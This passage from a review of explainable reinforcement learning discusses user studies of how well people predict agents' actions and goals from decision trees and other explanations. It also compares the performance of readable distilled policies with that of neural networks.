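Accuracy never differed to a statistically significant degree between the two kinds of tree. Participants answered faster with the complete tree when the contrastive tree was large, whatever the size of the complete one. They never answered significantly faster with the contrastive tree, even when it was much smaller. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's strategy in mind took extra effort. If so, a tree's size is a poor measure of the effort it takes to use when the reader must also remember something that isn't shown.

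The error rates are more worrying than the comparison. Participants got between 8% and 28% of the answers wrong with trees of at most ten leaves, even though they had passed a practice test and the researchers had told them to put accuracy before speed. Engineers checking a real controller would probably take more care than paid online participants. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a person can follow a small tree without mistakes, as papers on interpretable policies often assume.

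### From the next action to the goal

Someone can predict an agent's next action without knowing its goal. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people could identify an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one that was larger the sooner the agent lost a life. A hundred participants saw the explanations and had to choose the right goal from the four, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

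| What participants saw | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The third row is the most relevant to simulatability. These participants knew exactly what the agent would do next, but this barely helped them identify its goal. A small tree would also let a person work out the next action, and it would show the conditions behind that action and what the agent would do in other situations. It might therefore help people identify the goal better than a bare description does, though Towers and colleagues didn't test readable policies.

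The result in the second row is less encouraging than it looks because participants did well mainly on the agent whose goal was to lose a life. They could identify that goal because it was the only agent that had negative expected rewards. For the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. For example, participants tended to think that the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots.

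The participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation, and how easy it made the task, did not correlate with their accuracy. More confident answers were more often right with the videos, but more often wrong with descriptions of the next action.

Zhang and colleagues, who studied the simulated rescue mission, report that people predicted the agent's future actions more accurately with language explanations based on a distilled tree. Participants found these explanations as helpful for prediction as ones written by a human expert.

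### Accuracy, speed and trust

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that ratings of confidence or understanding capture only people's opinions, and that researchers should also measure what people can do with an explanation. The results from Ms. Pac-Man support their argument. The abilities to measure depend on why people need to understand the policy.

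For understanding an agent, what matters most is how accurately people can predict its actions. They should predict the actions of the agent itself, not those of a distilled copy. A good test would also include states where a shortcut and the intended cue lead to different actions, such as those in a game of Pong with a motionless opponent. None of the prediction studies above chose states this way.

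For interpretability to safeguard deployment, it must help reviewers recognise a bad policy. Two studies gave people tasks closer to a reviewer's job than predicting the next move in a maze. Participants in *xSRL* (2024) saw explanations of three safe and three unsafe agents and judged whether each would reach its goal safely. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 70 people without AI expertise tried to identify what had caused an agent to fail, some with explanations and some without.

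How quickly a person can understand a policy matters if a supervisor has to step in while the agent is acting, but much less in a review before deployment, when an engineer can spend a day studying a decision tree.

Trust is useful only if it is higher for agents that deserve it. An explanation that makes people trust a safe agent and an unsafe one equally makes deployment more dangerous. In *ReShap*, participants gave one trust rating after reading one tree, so even a high rating would not show whether they would have trusted a worse policy less. The study in which physicians reviewed sepsis advice provides better evidence, because the researchers knew which recommendations were unsafe and could count how many the physicians stopped.

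### What readability costs in return

Kohler and colleagues found no fixed trade-off between interpretability and return, and more interpretable policies sometimes earned more. The kind of policy that best combined the two varied by task. It was a small network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong. This makes some sense, because controlling a lander requires weighing its speed, angle and height together, while Pong mostly requires comparing two positions.

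The performance loss grew with the difficulty of the task. On simple control tasks, the distilled policies almost always matched their teachers. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average. None of them reached the score that counts as solving Seaquest, where the object list has 180 inputs. This suggests that readable policies may struggle with large inputs, but with only 400 Atari policies and a limit of four hours per experiment, it doesn't prove that no readable policy could solve the game.

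*ReShap* compares three kinds of distilled policy. The table gives each one's return as a percentage of its teacher network's.

| Task and teacher | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
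| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression failed because it picks an action by calculating one number and rounding it, so a result of 6.76 means action 7. If the inputs favor actions 1 and 3 equally, it may output 2, which could be the worst choice available because the action numbers are only labels. Logistic regression avoids this problem by giving each action its own score.

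Reporting a copy's return as a percentage of its teacher's can also make the copy look better than it is. The 198.4% in the last row probably reflects a weak teacher more than an excellent copy. In the same row, the tree chose the teacher's action in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, yet the tree's return was less than a quarter of logistic regression's.

Perfect scores can mean little when an agent always takes the same action, as two A2C agents in *ReShap* did. One took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states of Ms. Pac-Man, and the other took action 4 in all 278,159 states of RoadRunner. Their distilled trees have a single leaf, match the networks perfectly and lose no return. They would also score extremely well on time per decision and size. *ReShap* rightly treats these results as uninformative for comparing methods. However, a one-leaf tree immediately shows a reader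 that the agent ignores the screen, which is worth knowing before deploying it.

Sometimes a readable policy performs no worse than a neural network. Silva and colleagues built a simulation in which two drones have to stay close to two spreading wildfires. Their soft tree averaged −32.0, where 0 would be perfect, and hardening it into a readable tree lowered the score to −36.4. The best neural network scored −86.7. The readable tree never uses the actions for moving south or east. This suits the simulation, because the fires always spread towards the northwest, but a drone with this policy would probably lose a fire that spread the other way.

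That tree learned from the reward, whereas an ordinary tree fitted to recorded decisions in the same task scored −67.9. Kohler and colleagues' policies and those in *ReShap* were all distilled, so their performance losses include whatever was lost in copying. As the example of the road with potholes showed, a small tree can represent a good strategy that it will never learn by imitating a network. Part of the performance loss measured for readable policies therefore comes from the training method, and better methods may reduce it.
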